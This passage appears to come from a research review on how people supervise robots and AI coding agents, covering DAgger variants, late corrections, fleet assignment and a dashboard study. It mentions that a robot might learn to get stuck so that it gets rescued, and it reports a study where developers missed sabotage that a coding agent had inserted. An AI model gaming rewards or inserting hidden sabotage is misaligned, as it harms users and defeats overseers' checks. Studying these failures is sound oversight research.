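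Neither method helps an operator who has lost track. If the operator needs three more seconds to work out which arm failed, the even spread assigns no blame to the grip, which is by then too old, and the curve assigns almost none. If the operator presses the button immediately while arm B is selected, the blame goes to four sound actions by B. TAMER allows for a person's reaction time but assumes the person was watching the right robot.

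The Deep TAMER experiment met that assumption. Nine people each trained a program to play the video game Bowling, and the programs outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training and an expert player after fifteen. People can evidently rate a game better than they play it, but each trainer had only one program to watch. The experiment compared game scores and did not test what the trainers had noticed.

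### Taking the controls

A correction gives a robot more information than a rating, because it shows what to do instead. The simplest way for a robot to learn from people's actions is to copy recordings of them, but a small error can take it into a situation the recordings don't cover. An older algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by letting the partly trained program control the robot some of the time while a human keeps indicating what they would do. At each step, the algorithm makes a weighted random choice between the human's action and the program's.

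In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that people give poor examples under this arrangement. A driver steers partly by feeling how the car responds. If the car doesn't respond to some of the driver's inputs, the controls seem to lag, and the driver may compensate by steering harder. The program then learns this exaggerated steering instead of normal driving. In their test of DAgger, the human's action was used in 85% of steps in the first round of training but only about 44% in the fifth.

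HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated") gives the human uninterrupted control instead:

1. The program learns to copy a set of recorded human actions.
2. It drives while the human watches. The human takes over on judging the situation unsafe, steers back to safety and then returns control.
3. The system records the human's actions only while the human has control.
4. The program trains on everything recorded so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

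Kelly and colleagues tested this on a road with parked cars to weave between, starting with 10,000 recorded actions and adding up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the human had the least control. That fits the argument about bad examples, but the researchers didn't directly measure the examples' quality. In a small test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger program had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and copying programs each had one collision; the DAgger program left the road once and the copying program six times.

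HG-DAgger depends on an alert human. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsuitable when the expert can't quickly identify and react to danger, which would rule out many people who supervise several robots at once.

A late takeover would also distort the system's measure of risk. The driving program consists of several neural networks, and the system records how much they disagree each time the human takes over. It averages the last quarter of these values to set a limit, above which it classifies a situation as risky. In simulation, cars that started in situations below the limit had 0.6 collisions per kilometer, compared with 7.5 for those that started above it. But an inattentive human would tend to take over when the networks already disagreed more, which would set the limit too high. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the limit by a fairly small factor made the system classify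 dangerous areas as safe.

### What a late correction teaches

If the human takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues found that simulated robots learned less well from such late corrections than from prompt ones. In their tests with human experts, the experts also delayed without being told to, sometimes because they didn't react in time and sometimes because they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the program would recover.

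One remedy is to ask experts how late they stepped in. The method assumes that errors add up and that an expert steps in when the recent total passes a tolerance, which is low for an attentive expert and high for a distracted one. Suppose the tolerance is 4 for an attentive expert and 10 for a distracted one. If the distracted expert stepped in during one drive and the attentive expert let another pass, the first total was above 10 and the second was at most 4, so the first drive was worse. If the attentive expert stepped in and the distracted one didn't, the first total was above 4 and the second was at most 10, so either drive could have been worse.

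From many such comparisons, the program learns a penalty for each action and avoids actions with high penalties, even in situations where no expert has shown it what to do. In simulations of driving and of a humanoid robot, this reduced crashes without worsening the programs' performance.

The method's weak point is that it assumes experts know in hindsight how late they were. Someone who never saw the robot leave the path can't say when it left, and self-ratings of awareness have been unreliable in other experiments. If a distracted expert claims to have been attentive, the program will treat their silence as evidence that the errors totaled at most 4, when they may have totaled 9.

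An operator may intervene late out of patience rather than lost awareness. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices differed significantly from both intermediate and expert users in when they intervened. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to recover. The scenario affected timing more than expertise did. A program that learns from interventions would need a way to distinguish a patient operator from one who wasn't looking.

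Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (*Q-OIL*, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs across three handling tasks. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, and the quality of its latest action barely predicted whether they would. The action just before a takeover is therefore often not the one that caused the problem, and a program that treats it as the mistake may learn incorrectly.

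The corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations of the tasks. They also often followed a different plan from the robot's, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grip it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that supervisors can't see the robot's full strategy. A supervisor who understands the scene perfectly may therefore still not know what the robot is trying to do.

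Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion to explore, and adds a small bonus reward to the actions a human took. That creates a new danger. Reinforcement learning passes the value of a reward back to the actions that led to it, so the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. To prevent this, the program keeps one estimate of value that includes the bonus and another that doesn't. It updates the estimate with the bonus toward

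task reward + bonus + γ × Q(next state)

where Q is the estimate without the bonus and γ is slightly below 1. The bonus counts for the human's action but doesn't reach the actions before the takeover. In simulation and on real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

### Letting the robot ask for help

If people are poor at noticing when a robot needs them, the robot could request help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm in which the robot estimates novelty and risk at each step. Novelty is how much the actions chosen by several copies of its control program differ, and a large difference indicates that the robot hasn't seen a similar situation. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task. The risk estimate can identify a step that is familiar but delicate, such as fitting a ring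 over a peg.

1. The operator sets a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of steps.
2. The robot sets its limits for novelty and risk so that about 1% of its past situations exceed each one.
3. It asks for help when either estimate passes its limit.
4. It takes control back only when its own choice of action is close to the human's and its risk is below a stricter limit, so that control doesn't switch back and forth.
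5. It retrains on the human's actions after each attempt.

In simulation, a robot trained this way fitted the ring over the peg by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain copying. Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three and decided when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger and two earlier algorithms in which the robot asks for help, they played a card-matching game until a chime signalled a request.

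| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Time spent steering robots | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Pairs of cards found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

People who watched the robots continuously completed fewer tasks and reported more mental load and frustration than people who played cards until ThriftyDAgger asked for their help. This is good evidence that well-timed requests can work better than constant watching, at least with three robots and non-expert supervisors.

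But the experiment made it easy to catch up after a request. The simulation waited for a key press whenever a person had control, so someone could look up from the cards and take ten seconds to understand the scene without losing any robot time. With real robots, the other two would have kept moving. The researchers measured workload and frustration but not whether people understood what had gone wrong when they took over.

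A robot using ThriftyDAgger, like a driverless taxi that calls a remote agent, can't request help with problems it doesn't detect, and an operator who is playing cards is unlikely to notice them.

### Dividing a few people among many robots

In a large fleet, several robots may request help at the same time. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to assign a small group of people to them. At each step, the software ranks the robots by a priority score. A person who has just started helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which limits switching. Anyone free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score, and robots that score zero get no help. All the robots then learn from the recorded corrections.

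The researchers' preferred version, C.U.R., prioritizes robots that have failed and need resetting, then those that are uncertain, then those at risk of failing. Early in training, it leaves failed robots where they are so that people can spend their time on corrections that improve the shared program.

Hoque and colleagues judged each version by its return on human effort:

(people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

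The researchers simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking and a robot hand turning a cube. C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods, but its advantage partly disappeared when they tested the trained robots without further corrections. For the humanoid, C.U.R. led to 771 successes, only slightly more than the 746 from assigning help at random. For the hand, random assignment did better, with 7,360 successes to C.U.R.'s 6,033.

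In the simulation, fully trained control programs stood in for human supervisors. The researchers assumed that humans have "perfect situational awareness" and can switch between robots without delay. These assumptions remove two of the main limits on fan-out, so the simulation can't show how many robots ten real people could teach.

A physical test used four robot arms that pushed blocks, with the researchers as the two remote supervisors. C.U.R. still did best, but only by a small margin. The researchers suggest this is partly because a person may choose any of several equally good pushes. The robots then become uncertain about which to copy and may ask for help they don't need.

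A future experiment could test awareness directly by pausing just before some takeovers and asking the operator which robot had failed, what it had done wrong and when. The researchers could then train one program on corrections from people who answered correctly and another on the rest, and compare the two to measure how much less useful uninformed corrections are for training.

### Corrections for fleets and large robot models

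Recent work applies human feedback to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a fleet of 16 two-armed robots improved a shared model with data from their own runs and from human interventions. Average success reached 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. That average doesn't show how much the interventions contributed.

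Other projects try to limit the damage from bad corrections. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because these robots are hard to steer remotely. It cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot's hand jump and perform worse afterward.

*BEE* (2026) weights each part of a correction by 1 divided by its predicted variance, so the parts that people make consistently count more. If people's corrections typically vary by 1 mm sideways and 4 mm in height, the sideways part gets 16 times the weight. This should filter out random differences but not shared errors. Operators who all look through the same badly angled camera may make nearly the same wrong correction.

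In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, operators reset the scene and label the outcome of each attempt, but don't correct the robots' movements. They can do this without following every movement, and the timing of the label doesn't matter. But the learning program has to infer which action caused a failure, and an operator who overlooks a cracked mug will still label the attempt a success.

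These projects mostly adapt the learning program to imperfect supervisors. It may be easier to inform the supervisors better. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), each participant first watched three of the robot's attempts to learn what it could do before deciding when to take over. The study had no comparison group without this preview, so we don't know how much it helped.

### Supervising several software agents

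Developers who run several AI coding agents at once also have to notice when one needs them and then redirect it correctly. *ParallelPilot* tested a tool for this with 16 developers at Microsoft. Each developer spent 20 minutes on one small software project with the tool and 20 minutes on another with ordinary coding assistants. Each project had six tasks, including two that required changes to the same file and two others that depended on each other. The tool helped plan the work, kept a log for each agent and showed on a dashboard which agents had finished or were waiting for an answer.

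| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "I knew what each agent was working on" (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster with the dashboard. They felt much better at noticing when an agent needed them. They also felt somewhat better at knowing what each agent was doing, but this gain narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. They felt no more successful at redirecting agents, so the dashboard apparently didn't help them decide what to do once they knew where to look.

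The developers didn't have to review or merge the code, so the study can't show whether they would have caught bad work. *ParallelPilot* cites another study, in which 94% of more than 100 developers working with coding agents failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked the work of AI agents, one at a time. They ran tests and inspected the results but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they found varied considerably from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. A developer who supervises three agents has less time to check each one and can't rely on feeling unsure to know when to look more closely.
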